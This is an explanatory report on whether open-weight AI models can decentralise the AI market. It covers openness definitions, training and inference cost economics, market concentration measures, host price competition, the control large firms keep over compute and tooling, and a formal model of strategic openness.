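# Can open-source AI make the AI market more decentralised despite high data and compute costs?

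## What an open model is and what a decentralised AI market would mean

Open-source artificial intelligence is the practice of publishing AI models so that people outside the organisation that built them can run, study and change them. The name comes from open-source software, where programmers publish a program's code for anyone to reuse. Most of the best-known AI products are not published this way. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on machines that their makers own or rent, and customers pay for the answers to their requests. Few organisations can afford the computing power ("compute") and data needed to build such models, so economists have worried since at least 2023 that a handful of firms will end up with the whole market. Open models might prevent this, but that depends on what exactly their makers release and which part of the market is considered.

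### How developers make a model and run it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that set the strength of the connections in an artificial neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it text from the internet. In pre-training, they feed the network this text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once.

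The rest of this report uses two units of compute. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, so a thousand GPUs running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A chip that performed 10^15 FLOP per second would perform 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour, so 24,000 GPU-hours would amount to roughly 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge, and post-training makes it useful and well-behaved. In post-training, developers train the model on worked examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. This stage needs much less compute than pre-training but a good deal of human labour. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model for a particular use, and organisations other than the model's maker can do it. A hospital that has the weights, for example, can train the model further on its own radiological images. Developers can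 also train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a shortcut called distillation.

Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. It also uses GPUs, with a little computation for each token the model reads or writes. Newer "reasoning" models write long intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more compute per request.

### Degrees of openness

A maker can release more or less of this. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build one of the most open model families, treats openness as a spectrum, with NVIDIA's Nemotron models as the standard example of models in the middle.

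| Degree | What outsiders receive | What they can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Answers, through the maker's service or a partner's | Send requests, on the maker's terms | GPT, Claude |
| Open weights | The trained weights | Run the model on any suitable machine, fine-tune it, sell access to it | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM |
| Open weights and much of the data | The weights and a good part of the training data | The same, and study much of what went in | Nemotron |
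| Fully open | Weights, code, and the training data or a full recipe for it | Rebuild the model, if they can pay for the compute | OLMo, Pythia, SmolLM |

In this report, a model counts as open-weight whatever its licence says about further use, though some licences limit what a large business may do with it. Sources label these models differently. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) classifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as "partially open", while Lambert includes it in his timeline of open-weight models. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run the European Open Source AI Index, dropped the single label and score each model on fifteen features instead.

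The Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the definition of open-source software, has published the closest thing to an official definition of open-source AI. Under this definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make these freedoms usable in practice, the maker must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information". The last requirement is the most demanding, because the maker must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how the developers selected, labelled and filtered it, in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

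The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires developers to share all the training data they legally can, give a full account of where to get data that is on public websites or for sale, and describe in detail any data that nobody may share. Some people argue that a model is open source only if all its training data is released, since otherwise nobody can fully reproduce or check it. The Initiative's reply is that privacy law stops a hospital from publishing patient records, and copyright law often lets a developer train on a text without letting that developer redistribute it. Requiring all the data would therefore limit open-source AI to models trained on freely shareable data.

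Even this softer rule excludes most of the famous names. When volunteers tried the definition out, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, because of missing components, incompatible legal terms or both. Things have not improved at the top end since. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that not one came with the data recipe. (The ten-point list that Mozilla prints beside this result is the Initiative's older definition for software, which has no rule about training data. The requirement comes from the AI definition.)

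Some fully open models do exist. Mozilla counted notable releases, and its introduction praises a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together. That model, Apertus, stood near the top of Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's index in August 2026, along with YuLan-Mini from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence and OLMo from the research institute Ai2. But these models are fairly small. The Apertus version in the index has 70 billion parameters and the OLMo version 32 billion, against 675 billion for Mistral Large 3, which ranks much lower. Among models that compete on capability, "open" in practice means open weights, so outsiders can run and adapt the models but could not recreate them.

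### Why a large fixed cost favours few producers

The economics of AI models depends on two kinds of cost, training and inference. Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once per model however many people use it. Inference is a running cost, which somebody pays with every request. If training costs F, each request costs v to serve, and the model answers n requests over its life, the average cost of a request is F/n + v.

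In a hypothetical example, two firms each spend $200 million on training and 0.2 cents on serving each request. The larger firm answers 100 billion requests, so training adds 0.2 cents per request and the average cost is 0.4 cents. The smaller firm answers 10 billion, so training adds 2 cents and the average cost is 2.2 cents. At a price of one cent per request, the larger firm makes $600 million and the smaller one loses $120 million, even though its model and engineers are just as good.

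In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one producer could serve everybody more cheaply than several could, since each would have to pay for its own training. When they wrote, estimates put the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million. They also point to other barriers: scarce chips, scarce engineers and data that the big platforms already hold. Behind the frontier, where training is cheaper and more people know how to do it, they expected intense competition.

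The strength of the effect depends on the size of F relative to v, and v has changed over time. Suppose the two firms sell a reasoning model that costs 2 cents per request to run. Their average costs become 2.2 and 4 cents, so the smaller firm's average cost falls from more than five times the larger firm's to less than twice. This does not help a firm that cannot raise the $200 million.

A third firm that downloads an open-weight model of the same quality has an F close to zero, so it can serve requests at 0.2 cents and undercut even the largest producer. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes this shift as a game between the maker of a general model and a specialist who adapts it. As the maker moves from closed towards fully open, the specialist takes over the cost of running the model, and the maker can no longer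 charge for use and must rely on indirect rewards such as reputation. Openness therefore removes the fixed cost for everyone except the firm that paid it. If competition then drives the price down to v, nobody earns F back, and it is unclear why any firm would keep paying it.

### Decentralised at which layer?

The AI market is several markets stacked on each other. Chip firms design and make the processors. Cloud companies rent them out by the hour, and model builders use them to train models. Hosts run models on their own or rented machines and sell access, and application firms build products on top. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) traced links among some 9,700 organisations from public documents, and they stress that one firm often works at several of these layers. The 36 major model providers they started with include Amazon, Microsoft and Google,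 which are the three largest cloud companies, and NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips.

A layer of the AI market is decentralised when many independent firms hold significant shares of it and customers can switch between them. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is a standard measure of how concentrated those shares are. The Justice Department's *Guideline 1* defines it as the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. It ranges from near zero to 10,000, when one firm holds the whole market. US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800.

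Imagine two markets with eight sellers each. In the first, one firm has 65% and the other seven have 5% apiece:

65² + 7 × 5² = 4,225 + 175 = 4,400

In the second the shares are 20, 15, 15 and five times 10:

20² + 2 × 15² + 5 × 10² = 400 + 450 + 500 = 1,350

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The first market is as concentrated as one with 2.3 equal-sized firms and the second as one with 7.4, a difference that a count of sellers would not show.

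Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored the real layers on this scale as of July 2026. Usage of frontier models scored about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, both below the 1,800 line. Further up the chain, high-bandwidth memory scored 4,174 and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor scored 8,100. The machines that print the finest circuits scored the maximum of 10,000 because only the Dutch firm ASML makes them. On these figures, model building is among the least concentrated layers. This is in tension with *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which reported a consensus that concentration in general-purpose AI was high.

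The way usage is measured probably explains part of the gap. Akimitsu's usage shares, which Akimitsu labels a proxy, come from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many different models. Its customers are the people most inclined to switch models, and the data leave out people who use ChatGPT on a phone. The figure is therefore decent evidence that developers who shop around have a real choice, but weak evidence about everyone else.

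Measuring market concentration by host can also be misleading, and this matters more for open models than for closed ones. Suppose the eight sellers in the second invented market are all hosts selling the same open-weight model from one company. The index is 1,350 when measured by host, which makes the market look healthy, but 10,000 when measured by developer. Customers get low prices and can leave a bad host in an afternoon, but they still depend on one company to decide what goes into the next version and whether to release it at all. Many firms can sell a model for years without many firms being able to make one.

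Downloads are already concentrated in a small number of models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports, citing data from Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish models, that about 200 of more than two million models account for nearly half of all downloads. When the developers of those models do not release their data and code, everyone who builds on the models starts from those developers' design choices. Fine-tuning reduces this dependence, since an adapted model can differ a good deal from the original, but it does not give people the means to produce the original themselves.

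People give three answers to whether openness can decentralise AI. The first is that open weights have already decentralised the market, because hosts and smaller developers can now compete without paying for training. The second is that openness leaves the largest firms in control, because they own the chips and clouds and choose what to release. The third is that only public money and public computing resources can let more organisations build strong models of their own.

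## The case that open weights already spread the market

Microsoft organised an open letter in favour of open-weight models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it on X. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as a response to fears that the US government might ban or limit open weights, and counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The signatories argue that startups, universities and public institutions can now build on advanced models without paying to train one. They add that this creates competition in chips, cloud computing and applications as well as in models, and that customers who hold the weights need not depend on one provider.

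The signatories have very different interests. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta all signed, although Google and OpenAI keep their most capable models closed. Anthropic's name is not on the August list. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that NVIDIA benefits when many companies train and run models but none grows strong enough to design its own chips. (Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, and discloses this.) So a long list of signatures is poor evidence that the argument is right. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software projects, also signed, and people connected with them have worked out the economics in more detail.

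### One developer pays for training and many firms use the result

A company can avoid the fixed cost of training by either renting a closed model or downloading an open one, but the closed model's developer recovers that cost through its prices. Users of an open model pay only to run it, and they can also modify it.

An invented company shows how much this is worth. It sells software that checks insurance claims, and it needs a language model that knows insurers' rules. It has four ways to get one, with these assumed costs for the first year:

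- **Fine-tune an open model.** The company uses 20,000 GPU-hours, failed attempts included. At $2.99 an hour, the rental price that cuecloud quotes in *Why Open-Source Models Haven't Killed the Big Dogs*, this costs about $60,000. Engineers and training examples cost another $940,000. Running the model then costs $200 per customer.
- **Rent a closed model.** The company pays nothing up front and $1,200 per customer. The sixfold difference matches the average price gap that Nagle and Yue (2025) found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*.
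- **Train a cheap model of its own.** The company spends $5.4 million, the figure that Du (2026) gives in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* for DeepSeek-V3, then the same $1 million on fine-tuning.
- **Train an expensive model of its own.** The company spends $340 million, Du's figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and again $1 million on fine-tuning.

| Route | Total, 1,000 customers | Per customer | Total, 100,000 customers | Per customer |
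|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open model | $1.2 million | $1,200 | $21 million | $210 |
| Rent a closed model | $1.2 million | $1,200 | $120 million | $1,200 |
| Train a cheap model | $6.6 million | $6,600 | $26.4 million | $264 |
| Train an expensive model | $341.2 million | $341,200 | $361 million | $3,610 |

With fewer than 1,000 customers, the company should rent, because it sells too little to recover the $1 million. With 100,000, renting costs almost six times as much as fine-tuning. Training even the cheap model is not worthwhile for the smaller company, but for the larger one it adds only a quarter to the cost per customer. Open weights therefore help most when a firm has enough customers to pay for fine-tuning but too few to pay for training. The $5.4 million excludes the experiments before the run that produced the released model, so the real gap between the costs of fine-tuning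 and training is wider.

The comparison also assumes that all four models do the job equally well. If the closed one catches more fraudulent claims, an insurer might pay $1,200 for it.

### Rival hosts push prices towards the cost of serving

The $200 in the example depends on hosts charging roughly what it costs them to run the model. Anyone with enough GPUs can sell access to an open-weight model, so hosts have to compete. Nagle and Yue found 16 hosts selling DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 had five listings from Anthropic, Amazon and Google, all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

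The number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 27 early in 2025 to 90 late in the year, most of them serving mainly open models (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*).

It is harder to establish whether more hosts mean lower prices. Among open models, Nagle and Yue found a correlation of −0.23 between the number of hosts and the logarithm of the price. Models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and other differences between models could produce it. Comparing prices for a single model is more informative. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) did this for Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A batch of requests that would have cost 7,355 yuan at the official price cost 4,577 yuan, or 38% less, when a program chose among rival hosts. The hosts also differed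 a good deal in speed, so the cheapest one may not offer quite the same service.

The cost of serving a model depends on how busy the machines are. Suppose the $2.99 GPU generates 50 tokens a second for one user. That is 180,000 tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $16.60. If it could keep up that speed for 40 users at once, a million tokens would cost about 42 cents. A host that pools many customers' requests can get close to the lower cost, but a small company running its own copy usually cannot. So most small firms get the low price only by buying from a host, and large hosts have an advantage over small ones.

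Hosts also have a reason to cut prices only if they have spare machines to serve the customers they win. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, an essay written during Huang's brief resignation from NVIDIA in November 2026, Lambert (2026) writes that they lack these machines because Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so much capacity that hosts struggle to get chips. He sees "little margin competition" on open models as a result. Mozilla recorded a related price rise on 16 August, when DeepSeek increased its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase in an open model's list price.

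Some evidence from before the shortage also supports this. Demirer and colleagues compared day-to-day price changes across hosts of the same model and estimated a price elasticity just above one. At that elasticity, a host that raised its price by 10% would lose little more than 10% of its tokens, whereas in a pure commodity market it would lose nearly all of them. Customers may well move over weeks rather than days, which the estimate would not capture. Still, it suggests that hosts have some power over price.

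### The option to leave, and customers who stay

Supporters of open weights also claim that open models hold down the price of closed ones. In *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025), Frank Nagle, an MIT researcher and the Linux Foundation's advising chief economist, calls open models "the competitive floor that disciplines pricing". Mozilla's *Owners, not renters* raises concerns about terms as well as prices, comparing AI providers to landlords who can change the terms at any time.

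This argument draws on contestable markets theory, which William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig set out in 1982. If an airline charges far more than its costs on a route, a rival can move a plane onto the route, undercut the first airline, and move the plane elsewhere when the first airline cuts its fares. The rival loses nothing by leaving, so the first airline has to keep fares low from the start, even if nobody ever enters. The theory assumes that sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover when it leaves, are close to zero.

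Training a model badly violates this assumption, because a lab that spends $340 million on a model nobody wants cannot resell it as it could a plane. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, concedes this but thinks the mechanism still works, because customers can switch to open models that already exist. Alderson expects that a huge number of people would leave the frontier labs if they raised prices fivefold overnight, especially for less demanding work.

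This seems right for hosting. Once a developer has published the weights, somebody else has already sunk the training cost, and a host can rent GPUs by the hour and give them back. Entry is then cheap, but only up to the quality of the best open model. A closed developer can charge a customer at most:

closed price = open price + extra value of the closed model + cost of switching

If the open model costs $0.50 per million tokens, the closed one is worth $2 more to the customer, and switching costs the equivalent of another $0.50, the closed model's developer can charge at most $3. Customers who would never bother to switch also pay no more than $3, as long as the developer charges everyone the same price. But a developer that bargains with each large customer can give discounts only to those who threaten to leave. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin find in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*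 that a seller does best by offering a menu of prepaid budgets to buyers who value the models differently, and they extend the analysis to a closed leader with open-source competitors.

Some customers can switch models much more easily than others. A buyer on OpenRouter can do it by changing one string of text, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). But most customers use a model through other software, which manages its tools, permissions and memory of past work. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that closed labs are using this software to lock customers in. Krikorian advises developers to keep an open model ready even while they mainly use a closed one.

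Du's price history offers some support for the idea that open models restrain closed prices. Du finds a break in the trend in May 2024, after which prices fell faster. DeepSeek had just released an open model, DeepSeek-V2, at $0.14 per million input tokens, and OpenAI followed with GPT-4o mini at $0.15. However, in the same month OpenAI had itself cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5, so the timing cannot separate competition from OpenAI's own progress. (The test also picks whichever date gives the strongest result, which makes a break look more certain than it is.)

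The evidence is weaker for the most expensive models. DeepSeek launched R1, an open reasoning model, at $0.55 in early 2025, when OpenAI was charging $15 for o1. Du's price for reasoning models was $10 in the next quarter. Overall, flagship prices show almost no steady decline.

Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models vanished, the people who use them would have to spend an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion a year on the cheapest closed equivalents, about 1% to 3.5% of the market. This is a small sum because closed developers sell cheap models too. But the calculation assumes closed prices would stay the same, while the claim is that they would rise without open models.

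### Entering the market with an adapted model

Fine-tuning lets a company sell its own model without pre-training one. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of organisations with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Most of the newcomers specialised in open models, while the number of closed developers hardly changed. Some of the 85 had modified another organisation's model, so the count does not mean that all of them could build one from scratch.

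Du's concentration figures are probably the best evidence that the market has already spread. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. Du calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, based on an old threshold of 2,500, but it is still highly concentrated under the current US threshold of 1,800. DeepSeek's gain was also less than half of OpenAI's loss. Much of the rest presumably went to closed rivals such as Anthropic and Google, which would have competed with OpenAI even without open weights.

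Lambert thinks smaller developers are mostly entering the wrong part of the market. In *What comes next with open models*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that the best few models will win on general ability and that people who chase them with open models are "slightly deluded" about their chances. He expects the gap to grow because frontier training increasingly depends on data and practice environments that aren't on the public web. He would rather see small models that do one to three tasks extremely well.

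A company might take one small model and add several LoRA adapters (small sets of extra weights), each trained for a different internal job. A frontier model would plan the work and hand the repetitive parts to the small one. Lambert says such models could be ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper. If a task has 100 steps that each cost one cent on a frontier model, and a small model can do 90 of them at a hundredth of the price, the bill falls from $1 to about 11 cents. Mozilla makes a similar case for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, which run on hardware that many organisations already own.

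This is a plausible business for a firm with a small budget, but so far it is mostly a proposal. Lambert himself says that almost nobody is working hard on it, and that the businesses he talks to still find the best closed models better at most tasks. The small models would also need a good base model to build on. He considers Alibaba's Qwen the leading family and the main alternatives much weaker, and he worries about Qwen's future because important staff have left. The arrangement also still depends on the frontier lab. In the example, the lab loses 90% of its revenue per task but still sets the price of the ten steps that nobody else can do.

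### Reaching users through other firms' machines

Open weights can also help a developer that lacks the machines to serve its own customers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. It still planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that other companies can run K3 in data centres they have already built. This gives Moonshot users and influence that its own machines could not support, and he notes that it can still sell subscriptions and access itself.

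A closed developer could make the same arrangement by licensing its model to cloud companies, as Anthropic does. But it has to negotiate each deal and trust each partner with the weights, while Moonshot only has to publish the weights. But Moonshot earns nothing from other hosts' sales unless its licence requires them to pay. The strategy also needs hosts with spare machines, and if Lambert is right, few had them by November.

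### What happens if the releases stop

All of these benefits depend on somebody continuing to publish good models. Nobody can take back downloaded weights, so the insurance company in the example could run its model indefinitely, but that model would stay the same while closed models improved. If no new open model appeared and the closed one came to be worth $10 more per million tokens instead of $2, the limit on the closed model's price would rise from $3 to $11.

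Developers sometimes change their minds about releasing open weights. Alderson noted that Meta had kept its Muse Spark models closed after years of releasing Llama, and that Alibaba was increasingly offering new models first, or only, through its own service. Meta published an open-weight model again in August 2026. Lambert doubts that many companies have a financial reason to keep releasing open models, because competing seriously now costs billions of dollars. The one clear exception he gives is NVIDIA, which sells more GPUs when more people build on open models.

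Artzi contrasts this with open-source software, which programmers can build by donating their labour. A training run also needs hardware and electricity, which someone has to buy. Artzi adds that if the open developers train on the outputs of closed models, as some closed labs allege, they are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". In that case, the low price of an open model depends partly on customers still paying high prices for closed ones.

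A company that fine-tunes DeepSeek's models also learns very little about how to pre-train the next one, because the weights do not include the failed experiments or the engineers' experience. Distillation does not solve this either, since, as Alderson notes, it still requires a strong base model. Lambert quotes Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, on why nobody in the US had spent a few billion dollars to make an open model better than Kimi or DeepSeek. Patel answered that most of the people who could do it already work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

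The July letter's signatories seem to accept that published weights are not enough. They also ask the US government to expand access to compute for startups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets and training tools.

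## The case that openness leaves the largest firms in control

By appealing to the government, the signatories concede part of the case against them. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker make that case in *Open (For Business)*, a 2023 paper on how technology companies use the word "open". Wladawsky-Berger (2023), who writes a blog on technology and business, quotes the paper's starting point, that AI systems depend on costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies", so the promises of open-source software do not simply carry over to AI.

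The argument is that open models leave the largest firms in control of compute, data, development tools and distribution. Compute is the clearest example, since the companies that can train the largest models often rent computing power to everyone else. Developers usually keep their training data private even when they release a model's weights.

Tools are a less obvious source of control. Many developers build models with PyTorch, which Meta created. Widder and his co-authors argue that a company that steers such a tool gets outside work that fits its own systems. Tools can also tie a free model to paid hardware. Meta's code for running its first LLaMA models in 2023 needed CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its chips. A powerful enough card cost at least $1,599, according to Lee, Li and Widder's *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026). Large firms also have an advantage in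 distribution. Google, unlike a start-up, can reach users by putting its own model into the Chrome browser.

All of this is compatible with price competition between hosts, which lowers customers' bills without giving them any say over the next model.

Krikorian reports that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the money, which seems to support the critics. Low prices explain much of the difference, though. If closed models cost six times as much for the same work, as in Nagle and Yue's comparison, open models' third of the work would bring in about 8% of the revenue. Competition is supposed to lower prices, so the figures are better evidence of who can afford to train the next model than of who has power over customers today.

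### Knowledge that spreads and assets that do not

Economists reach a similar conclusion by asking why inventors often fail to profit from their inventions. In 1986 David Teece argued that an inventor's profit depends on how easily rivals can copy the idea and on who owns the "complementary assets", the other things a firm needs in order to sell it. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2025) applies this to generative AI. One of its examples is synthetic insulin, a market that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate through their brands and distribution, although patents on the formulation expired more than two decades ago.

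On this view, openness makes models easier to copy but doesn't give newcomers the other assets they need to compete. Azoulay and colleagues list six of these complementary assets in AI: computing facilities for training, the capacity to serve customers, safety procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and user feedback. A firm that is strong in these can make its model public and still keep its customers. Newcomers then build applications on other firms' models, much as app developers depend on the owners of smartphone platforms.

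Their main evidence is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. In March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Within a month, university groups and others had built a series of adapted models, and by the end of the year 30% of the language models that start-ups and academic groups introduced descended from LLaMA. Customers still adopted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The episode was short and happened when open models were much weaker, so it shows that adaptation can spread quickly without changing the market, but not that it never will change it.

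They also describe an exception that their theory explains well. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on a public archive of protein structures. The scientists who used it needed little help to run it. With the important assets public, an academic team soon produced a rival called RoseTTAFold.

The six assets do not seem equally likely to keep large firms in control. Anybody can download many of the benchmarks, and the authors think it is probably too early to say whether user feedback will give large firms a lasting lead. Computing capacity is a more likely source of one. In July 2026 Moonshot had one of the strongest open models in the world but had to turn subscribers away.

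### Giving away one product to sell another

Two products are complements when a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. A firm that sells one of them can profit by making the other free.

Suppose a chip company spends $200 million training a model and publishes it. If the free model leads customers to buy an extra $500 million of chips, and the company keeps 60% of that after costs, it earns $300 million and ends up $100 million ahead. If the extra sales are only $300 million, it earns $180 million and loses $20 million overall.

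Cloud companies can also gain by giving models away. Alibaba, the main example of this arrangement in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), publishes the weights of Qwen models and charges customers to fine-tune and run them on its cloud. A company that earns its money from advertising, as Meta does, can gain when outsiders improve a model it uses in its own products. Azoulay and colleagues add that openness can attract researchers and let a firm influence technical standards. They think the best hope for open AI may be a "rogue" technology giant that opens its models to hurt the other giants.

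This kind of openness lasts only while it is profitable. If another firm publishes an equally good model, customers will buy the chips anyway, so the chip company's own model no longer adds sales, and the company saves $200 million by not training the next version. A model may also become so good that selling access to it earns more than selling the complement. Azoulay and colleagues themselves call one firm's benevolence "a thin reed on which to pin hopes", and Meta's switches between open and closed releases in 2026 support their view.

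### Who controls the software that runs open models

Lee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on a person's own computer. Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023 so that people could use LLaMA without an expensive graphics card. It shrinks models by storing each weight in fewer bits, which makes the weights less precise. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. If open weights free people from large companies anywhere, they should do it here, because users don't need a cloud provider.

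The researchers collected 7,681 changes that the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. They sorted the changes by the part of the program they affected, worked out contributors' employers from email addresses and profiles, and also read company statements. The share of changes written by unaffiliated individuals fell from roughly 65% in the first quarters to about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work.

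Chip companies were especially active. About 800 changes concerned CUDA, but NVIDIA's engineers wrote few of them. AMD and the Chinese firm Moore Threads mostly added thin layers of code that translate CUDA instructions for their own chips. NVIDIA focused on Vulkan, a shared standard meant to work on any brand of graphics chip, and its share of Vulkan changes rose from almost nothing to about half by 2026. At least one of its additions uses a feature that only NVIDIA's hardware has.

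The companies that publish models wrote only 6.7% of the changes overall, and among the 69 model families with at least five changes, the typical publisher wrote none. The core team and people of unknown affiliation wrote most of the rest. In February 2026 Hugging Face hired the core team. People already found most open models on its site, and its engineers had helped write the code that downloads those models and converts them for llama.cpp, so one company is now involved in every step between publishing a model and running it.

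The counts are solid, but they measure work, and it is a further step to say that they measure control. The licence still lets anybody copy llama.cpp and continue without Hugging Face. A feature that makes NVIDIA's cards faster does not make AMD's slower. The study also contains good news for smaller chip makers. The CUDA version accounted for 24% of downloads among versions labelled by chip type, while NVIDIA takes 80–90% of the revenue from AI chips generally. Hugging Face is not a giant either, though Google, Amazon and NVIDIA are among its investors, and it reportedly turned down $500 million from NVIDIA to avoid having one dominant backer. (Widder co-wrote both this study and the 2023 critique, so the two are not independent.)

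Running models at home arguably replaces a few large gatekeepers with some smaller ones. Lee and colleagues propose requiring makers of large open models to supply tested code for at least one type of chip that does not use CUDA, and publicly funding maintenance.

### A formal model of how open a developer chooses to be

Xu and colleagues worked out when a profit-seeking developer would help its customers in ways that also help its rivals. In the November 2026 version of their paper, they consider an incumbent developer, a rival that arrives later, and a deployer, which adapts a model and sells an application to users. They define openness as anything that makes a model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation and tools.

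**Period 1.** Only the incumbent has a model. It chooses a fee w₁ for each unit of use, which can be high or low, and a level of openness η₁ between zero and a maximum η̄. The deployer then decides how much effort Q₁ to put into adapting the model. Users use the application in proportion to its quality, so Q₁ is also the amount of use. The deployer earns θ per unit, and c sets how expensive adaptation is, so its profit is

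(θ − w₁)Q₁ − cQ₁² / (1 + η₁)

and the effort that maximises this is

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) / 2c

A lower fee or more openness therefore means more use.

**Period 2.** The rival arrives and charges the low fee, and the incumbent has to match it to have any chance. Both make their models as open as possible, because no third period follows in which openness could hurt them. The deployer's cost of adapting each model is now:

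- incumbent's model: cQ₂² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η̄)]
- rival's model: cQ₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η̄)]

The number k measures how much the deployer learned from using the incumbent's model. This experience is useless with the rival's model, but the tools and documentation that the incumbent published are useful with both, which is why η₁ appears in the second line. Everything else is equal, so the deployer stays when

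kQ₁ ≥ η₁

Openness raises both sides, because it increases use and therefore learning, but it raises the right-hand side faster. To keep its customer, the incumbent must hold openness at or below

k(θ − w₁) / [2c − k(θ − w₁)]

In one example, θ = 5, c = 1, the high fee is 2.5, the low fee is 0.5, maximum openness is 1.5 and k = 0.26. The ceiling is 0.65/1.35, or 0.48, with the high fee. The low fee raises it to 1.17/0.83, or 1.41, because cheaper access leads to more use and more learning. The incumbent then has three strategies worth considering.

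| Strategy | Fee, period 1 | Openness, period 1 | Use, period 1 | Use, period 2 | Deployer in period 2 | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.13 | 14.06 | Switches to rival | 7.81 |
| Defend | 2.5 | 0.48 | 1.85 | 8.33 | Stays | 8.80 |
| Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 13.55 | Stays | 9.49 |

Under a Harvest strategy, the incumbent opens everything, charges as much as it can and accepts losing the deployer as a customer. Under Defend, it keeps the high fee and withholds tools and information that would make leaving easier. Under Dominate, it sells cheaply so that the deployer becomes expert in its model, and it can then be fairly open. Dominate is the most profitable strategy here.

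The incumbent's strategy changes when learning is weaker. If learning strength, k, is below 0.192, the incumbent harvests, meaning it stops trying to keep its customers. Between 0.192 and 0.237, it defends its customer base. As learning strengthens, openness drops from 1.5 to about 0.32 at the first threshold, rises gradually to 0.42, and then jumps to 1.14 at the second. A fairly open model may therefore come from a firm that has given up on keeping its customers or from one that is confident of keeping them.

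### When compulsory openness backfires

Suppose a law requires full openness, so η₁ must be 1.5. In the example, the deployer will leave in period 2 whatever the incumbent charges, so the incumbent has no reason to keep its period 1 fee low and raises it from 0.5 to 2.5. Use in period 1 falls from 5.42 to 3.13 even though the model is more open. Use in period 2 rises a little, from 13.55 to 14.06, because the rival's model is now easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues define welfare as the profits of all three firms plus the benefit to users. It falls from 158.7 to 154.2, a result they call the openness trap.

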